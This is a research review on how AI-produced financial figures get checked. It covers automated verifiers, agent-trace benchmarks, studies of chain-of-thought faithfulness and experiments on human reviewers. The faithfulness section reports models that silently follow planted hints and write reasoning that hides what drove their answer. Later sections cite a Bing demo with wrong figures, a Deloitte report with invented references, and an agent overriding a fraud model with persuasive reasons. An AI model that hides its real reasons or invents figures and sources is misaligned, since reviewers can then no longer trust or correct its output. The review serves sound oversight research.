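GPT-5.5 had only 34 accepted answers on FinanceBench, so the true share of accepted answers that are right could be as low as about 90%. It had 560 on XBRLFiling, where the true share is probably above 99%.

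XBRLFiling is also an unusually favorable test, because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the same XBRL records of subtotals that VeriFin uses as a source of formulas. That probably explains why VeriFin abstained on at most 3% of those questions, compared with 18% to 51% on FinanceBench and 20% to 38% on TAT-DQA. FinanceBench is not entirely independent either, since 19 of the 59 metrics in the registry are specific to it.

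The share of VeriFin's rejections that are mistaken depends on how accurate the original answers are. GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 XBRLFiling questions wrong. VeriFin rejected all three, along with 37 right answers, so more than nine in ten of its rejections were mistaken. A firm that released every answer would have had an error rate of 0.5%. On TAT-DQA, a firm using VeriFin could release 282 of the 403 answers, and people would have to check the other 121, most of which would be right answers or abstentions.

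Some false rejections came from the same kinds of error that VeriFin is supposed to catch. In one case, VeriFin checked a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against facts from fiscal 2026. In another, it treated the net value of property and equipment as the gross value and subtracted depreciation again. Z3 applied the conditions correctly in both cases, but the conditions did not match the problem being checked.

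Abstentions sometimes occurred because there was no approved formula, because the model under test had given no usable number, or because the necessary values were in the filing but the software could not connect them to the concepts in the question. An abstention is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and a firm that treats it as a rejection will discard many correct figures.

### FinGround

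*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks whole prose answers and then tries to repair them. The system splits an answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, including numerical, temporal and computational. For a numerical claim, it compares the value, unit, period and entity with a table cell. For a computational claim, such as a profit margin, it picks one of 47 formula templates, finds the inputs and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of up to 0.5%.

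Each claim is then labeled "supported", "contradicted" or "unverifiable". A language model rewrites the contradicted and unverifiable claims and adds a citation to the passage or table cell. A firm can also have the system delete those claims.

On 1,200 test answers, 92.7% of the claims that the system flagged were unsupported, and it found 90.2% of all the unsupported claims. It did much worse when a wrong number was close to the right one, finding only 71.4% of 50 claims with wrong numbers within 5% of the true value. ExxonMobil's $4,892 million is about 1.3% below the right figure, so the system might miss an error like this. Guo and colleagues recommend that people check every numerical claim when small errors matter.

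Removing unsupported claims did not make many more answers right. The table compares FinGround's results on FinQA with those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which reasoned in writing before answering.

| System | Unsupported claims | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its original search tool | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o with FinGround's search tool | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround, rewriting unsupported claims | 3.6% | 75.1% |
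| FinGround, deleting unsupported claims | 3.6% | 70.2% |

When both used the same search tool, FinGround made about a third as many unsupported claims as GPT-4o but gave slightly fewer right answers. These two rates measure different things, since one answer can contain several claims. Still, a user who needs the final figure gets little benefit from the checking unless the system also flags which figures to distrust. Guo and colleagues report that when the system had marked the claim as supported, the answer was right 94.7% of the time on average.

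Rewriting can also introduce errors. In one example, the system changed the stated improvement in a company's operating margin from 3.2 percentage points to 1.2, but the correct figure was 1.1. Such errors appeared in 4.1% of rewritten claims, and in about 14% of answers that needed three or more rewrites.

Twenty-four analysts at one firm used FinGround for four weeks on 1,847 queries. They strongly preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph, and said the cell citations let them verify a claim in seconds instead of minutes. They also reported 27 errors that the system had missed. More than half were in calculated figures, usually because the search tool had not found the inputs. The count includes only errors the analysts noticed, so there may have been others.

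### Records of the agent's search

A detailed record of how an agent searched doesn't establish what its numbers mean. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 language models on 800 financial tasks, with 247 tools for fetching company data. As a benchmark, it grades completed runs and does not control whether a figure is released. Its nine measures cover the choice of tools, efficiency, the use of the data and the final answer.

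The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.90 out of 1 for choosing the same tools as a reference run, but only 3.23 out of 5 for its use of the data and 2.65 out of 5 for factual correctness. Many agents evidently fetched useful data and then misused it. Claude Opus 4.6 and two other tested models produced the original reference runs, which may have helped their tool-choice scores, although experts reviewed every run.

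An agent can score well on some measures by doing very little. The small model Qwen-3.5-9B scored 0.11 for tool choice, but it got perfect scores for efficiency and for avoiding duplicate requests because it made so few requests.

Cao and colleagues also trained models on good runs. The tool-choice score of one model with 32 billion parameters rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but the quality of its final answers fell from 2.00 to 1.93 out of 5 because many runs ended without an answer. A second stage of training, in which the model learned to prefer good runs over its own bad ones, raised answer quality to 2.71.

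A language model scored correctness and use of data. A second language model ranked the 13 models in nearly the same order but scored more strictly, giving Claude Opus 4.6 1.93 for correctness instead of 2.65. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether one is good enough. None of the nine measures checks the binding of individual numbers. A run that ended with 256 shares for Point72 would lose marks for a wrong answer, but the score would not show that the problem was scope.

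The system in *Auditable by Construction* stores evidence in a graph that links each company to its filings, each filing to its pages and each page to the evidence on it, so every item it retrieves comes with its source. A fixed rule also prevents a search about one company from returning another company's documents.

The paper compares this system with ordinary keyword search on 145 FinanceBench questions.

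| | Graph system | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the wrong company | 0% | 16.8% |
| Evidence from the wrong period, where the question names one | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| Match between cited and correct sources (out of 1) | 0.515 | 0.463 |
| Right answers | 11.0% | 11.7% |

All 426 items that the graph system retrieved could be traced back to a company, filing and page. But its answers were right no more often than those from keyword search, and only about half of the citations matched the correct sources. Scores were low partly because the language model was small and the automatic marking was very strict. When another model reviewed 30 answers per system more leniently, it judged 30% of the graph system's answers and 23% of the keyword search answers to be right, a difference too small to mean much with so few questions.

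In one example, both systems correctly gave Amazon's net income for 2019 as $11,588 million. Keyword search had ranked a page from Nike's annual report first. The graph system retrieved only Amazon pages, but two of its top three came from fiscal 2017. Its search required the company to match but treated the period as one factor in the ranking. The trace makes this easy to see and the design easy to change, but a reader who saw only that every item had a complete source chain could miss the mismatch in periods.

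Even a perfect trace shows only where the evidence came from. The language model could still copy the wrong row from the right page or ignore the page. *Auditable by Construction* also acknowledges that it did not test whether its traces help reviewers catch errors or work faster.

### What the checkers can still miss

VeriFin relies on the company's XBRL tags, so a tagging error can make it misjudge an answer. Suppose a company's revenue rose 7.7%, from $1,300 million to $1,400 million, but the company mistakenly tagged one segment's $1,250 million as last year's total. VeriFin will verify an answer of 12% from an agent that uses the tag and reject the correct 7.7% from an agent that reads the total on the printed page. FinGround has a similar limit, because "supported" means only that a claim agrees with the source the system retrieved.

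A tag can also be correct but ambiguous. Companies differ in whether they count debt due within the next year as part of long-term debt. For 9 of NumTrace's 12 questions about long-term debt, the reference answer includes that debt, although the XBRL definition does not require this. A user who assumes it is excluded could be misled by a number that passes every check.

Many financial figures have no suitable tags. Form 13F uses a different data format, and the SEC's tagging rules for executive pay do not cover the deferred-compensation tables in NumTrace. A company's internal data may have no tags at all. VeriFin would probably have to abstain on these figures. Zhu and colleagues could assess them only because they had written rules for each type of filing, and bank loans or insurance claims would need new rules. But missing tags do not necessarily make a figure hard for an agent. The agents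 read the tagged financial statements as plain text, without the tags, and did about as well on the deferred-compensation tables.

FinGround can read an untagged table, but it does not check scope separately. In the Point72 case, it might compare the 256 shares with a row from a firm in the Point72 group and find that the value, unit and date all match. It would catch the error only if it treated the firm and the group as different entities.

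A misread question is harder to guard against, because the filing can't show what the user meant. In VeriFin, a language model interprets the question before any facts or formulas reach the solver. If the model interprets "debt due within one year" as only long-term debt, as agents in the NumTrace audit did, the software would look up ExxonMobil's $4,892 million, verify that wrong answer, and reject the right one, $4,955 million. It would have no reason to abstain, because it would have found a tagged fact, although for the wrong concept.

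## Whether written reasoning is accurate and helps people find errors

An automatic checker can misread a question in the same way as the agent it checks, so a person often has to judge whether an answer fits what the user asked. The agent's written reasoning helps with this only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer, and if readers can use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers test the first condition with experiments on models and the second with experiments on people.

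### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Suppose an analyst asks how fast revenue grew and adds, "I think it was about 10.7%." A model that would otherwise have answered 12% now answers 10.7% and writes out a calculation that produces that figure. The analyst's remark changed the model's answer, so a faithful account of its reasoning would include the remark.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is accurate by asking it the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models would follow a hint, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning it.

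In 2025 a team at Anthropic applied the method to two models trained to reason at length, planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a long explanation may still be incomplete. Training that rewarded right answers improved these rates a little and then stopped helping.

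Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and somewhat blunter hints. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them.

| Hint in favor of a wrong answer | Cases where it changed the answer | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
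| Hidden data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates also most resemble ordinary office work. A finance team's prompts may well include last quarter's figure or the number a manager expects.

Rates for single models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The rates also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the blunter hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model could all have contributed. Two methods of scoring the same responses can also give different rates, such as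 68.3% and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. A firm could use such rates to compare models within one study, but not to measure how often a given model's reasoning is faithful.

Users may not see the acknowledgment even when it appears in the model's reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A firm that stores only the final answer and its short explanation would lose this information.

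When a model calculates a figure, its failure to mention a hint may do less harm than these results suggest, because a reviewer can reject a wrong step without knowing that the analyst's hint caused it. The danger is greater when the question calls for judgment. If an analyst hints at the answer they would like, a model could choose whichever of two defensible denominators produces that answer, then justify the choice with reasonable arguments without mentioning the hint.

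### Steps that do not affect the answer

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model has written that revenue rose by 150 and concluded that it grew 12%. A researcher changes the 150 to 250, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. If the model now answers 20%, the answer depended on that step, but if it still answers 12%, the model did not use the altered number. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, and found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied greatly from task to task.

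In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered steps in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on questions it had originally answered correctly. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math problems, 22.3% on general academic questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Difficulty mattered much more than the type of alteration. When they changed numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% of the answers were wrong.

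Jia and Mu's experiment shows that on easy tasks the model's answer rarely depended on the one altered step. They conclude that the model doesn't use its written reasoning on these tasks, so reading it gives a monitor no information. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the right numbers were still in the question. The model may have returned to them and then written correct steps that did determine its answer, as a careful person would after finding a wrong number halfway through a calculation.

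Calculating a growth rate is closer to the grade-school problems, while a company valuation with dozens of steps is closer to the harder arithmetic. An early mistake in the written reasoning is therefore more likely to carry through to the answer in a long calculation. This reduces accuracy, but it also means that a reviewer who finds the mistake has good reason to reject the figure.

In another experiment from the same month, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*) had models follow chains of invented facts, such as finding the X of the Y of a made-up name. When they replaced the name in one step with another, Qwen3-4B's final answer changed to the one implied by the new name in 88.2% of cases. The task probably explains most of the difference from the 3.9%, because each lookup starts from the name found in the step before, while a short math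 problem gives most of its numbers at the start.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suspected that editing text exaggerates how much a model relies on its reasoning, because the model can reread the edited step. They left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal numerical state at that step with the state from a run that had found a different name. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, and the gap between this test and text editing was widest on the easiest questions. Some of that gap may come from the replacement method itself, since even replacing the internal state for the underlying fact in the prompt changed only 83% of answers. Both models were small, and neither was tested on financial questions.

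Long reasoning can also continue after the answer has stopped changing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely reasoning models were to give each answer after every step. The models often settled on an answer suddenly, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps didn't change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. Some of the later text may look like a second check of the calculation, but a reviewer shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

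A model's uncertainty may help identify unfaithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that the model tended to be less certain about less faithful answers, meaning that it assigned more probability to alternatives. A firm with access to those probabilities could send uncertain answers to a reviewer first, though it would miss unfaithful reasoning behind confident ones.

### Predicting a model's other answers

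Hint tests look for failures in situations designed to cause them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether explanations are informative in ordinary cases. If a model's explanation reflects how it decides, reading it should help someone predict the model's answer to a similar question.

They measured this as the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

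gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. A gain of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it made predictions less accurate.

The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and five other models made the predictions. Two of the seven datasets were broadly financial. One covers whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, and the other covers the outcome of a bank's marketing campaign. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about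 its decisions that an outsider could not supply.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

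A similar inconsistency could easily arise in company analysis. A model's written reasoning might give the total for reportable segments as the proper base for calculating a segment's share of revenue, but the model might then use total company revenue for the next company. A reviewer would need the trace for each ratio, because the explanation for one doesn't establish how the model calculated the others.

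Few faithfulness tests use financial tasks, and the numerical ones mostly use school mathematics or puzzles. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) is an exception that covers alerts about possible money laundering. One of its tests removes a piece of evidence that an explanation relied on and checks whether the explanation changes accordingly. A system that retrieved evidence before answering scored 0.57 out of 1, and one that also tested its explanations against altered cases scored 0.76. These results are useful evidence about decisions on suspicious accounts, but the task does not involve calculating a figure from a filing.

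### Students checking worked solutions

Faithful reasoning can still be hard to check, especially when it is a long block of text. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a better layout helps people find mistakes. They recruited 129 undergraduates from two US universities and excluded four whose response times suggested guessing or distraction.

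Each student saw ten solutions to grade-school math problems in one of four formats:

- **Ordinary text**, with the steps written out one after another.
- **Interactive text**, which shows one step at a time.
- **Interactive program**, which sets out the steps as lines of simplified code and tracks the value of each variable.
- **Interactive graph**, which draws the numbers as boxes and the operations as lines between them.

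The interactive formats also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers on screen, with a consistent color for each variable. Students had to decide whether each solution was right and, if not, identify the faulty step. One problem was to find the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The right answer is 5 feet times 10 feet, or 50 square feet, and a mistake in converting inches to feet would make the answer wrong.

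| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues compared each interactive format with ordinary text, using a Mann–Whitney test and correcting for multiple comparisons. Judgments were significantly better with all three, with p-values of 0.047 for interactive text, 0.023 for the program and 0.003 for the graph. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that a graph is better than a program. The differences in time were not significant either.

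At least two of the overall test results that Zhou and colleagues report are probably misprints. They compared the four formats on each measure and give the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for judgments, faulty steps and time. Three different sets of data would almost never produce the same statistic. Their comparisons between pairs of formats do vary by measure.

A larger problem is that nine of the ten solutions each student checked were wrong. Someone who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average for any format. An interface could therefore raise scores just by making students more suspicious. The results for locating the error are better evidence, because a student who always answers "wrong" still has to find the faulty step. Students scored 19 points higher on this task with the graph than with ordinary text.

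Every student saw some form of reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much reasoning adds to a bare answer. The problems also contained all the numbers needed, and college students could have solved them unaided, but a person checking a growth rate has to compare its inputs with the filing. The interactive layouts might help with that if they showed the source table in place of the problem, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

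### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Readers who can't solve a problem themselves are less able to find errors in an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers.

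| Material shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures do not support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People shown arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a seven-point difference between two groups could easily be chance, as could the four-point rise with one-sided arguments. The table does show that people without the relevant expertise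 accepted about half of the wrong answers in every group.

More worryingly, people judged the answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. They accepted 86.7% of the answers in those cases, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. People also rated the one-sided argument as the best guide to how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written that argument afterward to justify DeepSeek-R1's answer.

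Other experiments have found that explanations make people rely more on wrong answers. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which explanations of general-knowledge answers made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Providing sources made them rely less on wrong answers. The full-reasoning result may differ because the experiments asked different questions, or because the newer experiment had small groups.

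Kim's result for sources fits a pattern in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. This is only an association, and people who are already skeptical may be more likely to look at the evidence. Still, both results support giving a reviewer the page and table cell for each input along with the reasoning.

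A persuasive explanation can also make it seem reasonable to depart from a more reliable method. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an AI agent that could override a statistical fraud model and write its reasons for doing so. The reasons were coherent, but they gave misplaced confidence and were not evidence that the agent's judgment was better than the model's. A firm that lets an agent replace figures from an established system should therefore test whether the replacements are usually right.

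### Consumers checking credit decisions

The largest experiment on financial explanations involved consumers. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's FCA, showed 8,860 adults five invented credit decisions and paid them for judging each one correctly. Two decisions were right. The other three were rejections that contained different errors:

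- **Wrong input.** The algorithm used a record of a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- **Too much weight on one fact.** The algorithm rejected an applicant with an income of £180,000 purely because of debt collection accounts.
- **Relevant fact ignored.** The algorithm did not consider an applicant's income of £280,000.

Everyone saw the applicant's details. One group also received a list of all the data available to the algorithm. Another was told only which facts the algorithm had considered, how important each was and where it came from. A further group received the same information plus the exact decision rule, such as "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

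| Error | All available data | Facts considered | Facts considered and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant fact ignored | 51% | 36% | 31% |

The percentages are the share of people who challenged the decision. People detected each of the three errors less often when the rule was added, and the drop was largest for the decision that depended on a single fact. People who saw more about the algorithm's logic were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, even though they were worse at it on average.

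Belton and colleagues suggest that the exact rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether it was a good rule, though they did not design the experiment to test that explanation. If they are right, the same could happen with a reasoning program. A reviewer who sees "divide(150, 1400)" may confirm that the answer is 10.7% and never ask why the calculation divides by this year's revenue.

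The results are less clear for the two logic errors than for the wrong input. The researchers counted a rejection as an error when it disagreed with their own simplified prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. Someone could reasonably accept that a lender might refuse an applicant with recent debt collection accounts, whatever their income. But that would not explain why adding the rule changed people's judgments so much, since everyone saw the same five cases.

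The students and consumers faced different errors, so these findings don't necessarily conflict with the students' results, where a more structured account of the reasoning helped. Most of the students' solutions contained a step they could compare with the problem or recalculate. The consumers had no such check for a badly chosen rule, but they did well on the one error they could confirm directly. A clear trace probably helps most with miscopied inputs and wrong arithmetic, and it may make people less likely to question an unsuitable formula.

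### Auditors and loan officers

Professionals know more than these consumers, but experiments with professionals have mostly measured how much they rely on AI, not how many errors they catch. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a case about an insurance claims reserve, the money a company sets aside for future claims. Evidence from the audit firm's own specialist suggested the reserve was $28 million too low, a material amount. Some managers read that the specialist was a person, and others that it was an AI system. The specialist's memo either outlined the method and assumptions briefly or described them in much more detail.

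The managers then proposed an adjustment to the reserve, and a larger adjustment indicated more reliance on the specialist. With the brief memo, they relied less on the AI system than on the person. The fuller memo increased their reliance on the system and reduced their reliance on the person, so they relied on both about equally.

Commerford and Holman interpret this as a sign that detail made the managers weigh the evidence instead of its source. The experiment can't rule out that a detailed memo from an AI system is simply more persuasive. The specialist's work contained no planted mistake, so the experiment couldn't test whether managers who read the fuller memo would have been better at finding one.

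ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Prompting loan officers to question an AI system's recommendations, instead of accepting them automatically, improved both the accuracy and the fairness of their lending. This suggests that how a firm instructs its reviewers may matter as much as what it shows them. But an officer can make a good lending decision without checking how the system calculated any particular ratio.

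People may also choose not to look at an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans and could use an AI system's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the system penalized women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations would have improved their decisions by adding to what they already knew. A bank that stores a trace for every figure can't assume that a busy employee with a sales or repayment target will open it.

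The closest evidence on analysts comes from the FinGround trial, in which they said that links to table cells let them verify claims in seconds. This was their own impression of speed, and checking faster doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors. An experiment could test whether traces help by giving two groups of analysts the same set of right and wrong figures, with traces for only one group, and counting the errors each group missed.

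None of these studies measured how often a professional with a deadline catches a wrong figure. The students had no time limit and took about a minute per short solution, so checking 1,000 answers at their pace would take 16 to 18 hours. A reviewer under pressure may skip to the result. Commerford and Holman cite research suggesting that auditors sometimes only scan a specialist's memo for its conclusion.

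Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they should be at work. Nine in ten of the students' solutions were wrong, as were half of the exam answers and three of the five credit decisions. Someone who reviews figures from an agent that is right 98% of the time will mostly confirm correct answers and probably become less watchful. A firm could measure how well its staff catch errors by planting known ones among the figures they review at their normal pace and counting how many they find.

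## Cases, surveys and supervisory findings from practice

Unlike the people in these experiments, the JPMorgan Chase staff who used a new risk model in early 2012 had not been prompted to look for mistakes. They missed an error in a spreadsheet formula that anyone with the file could have read. The bank found the error only after it had begun to lose billions of dollars.

### The wrong divisor at JPMorgan

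JPMorgan's chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about $6 billion on a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported that an internal task force partly blamed a spreadsheet for the loss.

The spreadsheet helped to calculate the office's value at risk, a standard measure of how much a portfolio could lose. A one-day value at risk of $67 million at 95% confidence means that the bank expects to lose more than $67 million on about one trading day in 20. The model needed to know how much hazard rates, which measure the likelihood of default, typically moved. The modeler intended to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. Suppose a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%:

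| | As intended | In the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.2 | 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.2 |
| Divisor | (2.2 + 2.0) / 2 = 2.1 | 2.2 + 2.0 = 4.2 |
| Relative change | 9.5% | 4.8% |

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so dividing by the sum instead of the average halved every relative change. This also halved volatility, the typical size of these changes. For example, a portfolio might lose $5 million for each 1% relative rise in hazard rates, which have a daily volatility of 6%. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the portfolio's value at risk is 1.645 × 6 × $5 million, or about $49 million. With the wrong divisor, it would be calculated as about $25 million.

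The effect on JPMorgan's actual figure is less certain. The task force thought the error had probably halved volatility, but it could not say how much this lowered value at risk, because the error might not have affected every instrument and changes in correlation would have offset some of the effect. In May 2012 the bank went back to an older model and restated the office's first-quarter figure from $67 million to $129 million, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It's Time to Kill VaR* (2012). The models also differed in other ways, so the near doubling may not be due to the error alone.

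Written as reasoning programs, the two calculations differ by a single step:

- Intended: subtract(2.2, 2.0), add(2.2, 2.0), divide(#1, 2), divide(#0, #2)
- Spreadsheet: subtract(2.2, 2.0), add(2.2, 2.0), divide(#0, #1)

Rerunning the second program would return 4.8% every time. Investigators found the error by comparing the formula with what the modeler had meant to do, which a formula does not record. If they had seen only the $67 million, they might have suspected that it was too low, but they could not have said why.

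The formula was just as visible before the loss, but the people best placed to check it had little time or reason to. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* summarizes a US Senate subcommittee's findings that the analyst who wrote the model had never built a value-at-risk model before, felt rushed, and worked for the traders instead of the risk managers. He also ran the model, which contained untested components and depended on someone uploading key trading data by hand every day.

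The mistake also worked in the office's favor. The office had exceeded its value-at-risk limit in January 2012, and the new model brought it back under the limit. If the spreadsheet had doubled the office's apparent risk instead of reducing it, a trader would probably have checked the formulas within days.

A test of the model's results could have revealed a problem without anyone reading a formula. If the error had halved the whole value at risk, losses would have exceeded it on about 20% of days instead of 5%, or about 12 times in 60 trading days instead of three. Someone would still have had to read the formula to find the error. The test also depends on honestly reported daily losses, and JPMorgan later restated its first-quarter earnings because it doubted the traders' valuations.

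JPMorgan's experience shows that a visible formula error can go uncorrected even at a large bank with a risk department. It doesn't show how often this happens, because few spreadsheet errors are examined in a Senate investigation. The $6 billion loss came from the derivatives, but the spreadsheet made the position look safer than it was while the bank still had time to reduce it.

### Wrong figures and invented sources from AI systems

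Comparable investigations of figures that AI systems calculated for banks or auditors are hard to find, but their scarcity is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. Firms can quietly correct a wrong growth rate they catch before publication, and they cannot report errors they miss. Readers also cannot tell that an AI system produced a figure once an employee has pasted it into a document.

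One of the best-documented public examples is from February 2023, when Microsoft demonstrated its new Bing chatbot by having it summarize the quarterly results of Gap, the clothing company. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, compared the summary with Gap's own release. The chatbot had described all three of these figures as adjusted, meaning that they left out certain unusual items:

| Measure | Chatbot's "adjusted" figure | Gap's adjusted figure | Gap's unadjusted figure |
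|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% | 37.4% |
| Operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 | $0.77 |

The gross margin is a right-number-wrong-account error, because 37.4% appears in the release but is the unadjusted figure. The other two numbers were wrong whether adjusted or unadjusted. The chatbot gave no calculation for them, but their source was clear because the demonstration began with the release open in a browser. Microsoft's presenters evidently did not compare the chatbot's answer closely with the release, but Brereton did so within a week, using only that public document.

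Current models are far better at this task, so the case is weak evidence of how often they fail. It does show that the errors made public are the ones outsiders can check, as they could with Gap's results. No outsider could check a ratio that a bank's agent calculated from a borrower's private accounts.

In the best-known case from 2025, a report by Deloitte's Australian firm cited academic work that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A government department had commissioned the report, on how it enforced welfare rules, for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing its use of a language model and agreed to refund part of the fee.

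This was consulting work by an accounting firm, not an audit, and the faults were in the sourcing of the report's claims, not in a calculation. The references looked complete, and the faults showed only when someone tried to look them up. A false page number beside the 1,250 in a growth calculation would be just as easy to miss, and a reader could expose it just by checking the page.

Trials inside firms can reveal errors that never become public. In the FinGround trial, analysts reported about one missed error for every 68 queries, though they all worked at one firm and knew they were evaluating a new tool.

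### What British firms report about their systems

Surveys cover many more firms than these cases, but they record what firms say about themselves. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), produced with the FCA, is the fourth survey in a series. It was voluntary and stayed open until July 31, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's note *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The regulators published the results on October 26.

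DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which had detailed questions about agents. Eighty percent of the 105 already used agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms could report more than one kind of use:

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
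|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two percent of 105 is about two firms. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as making payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes. In most British firms, the main risk from a wrong figure is therefore probably that an employee believes it rather than that an agent acts on it independently.

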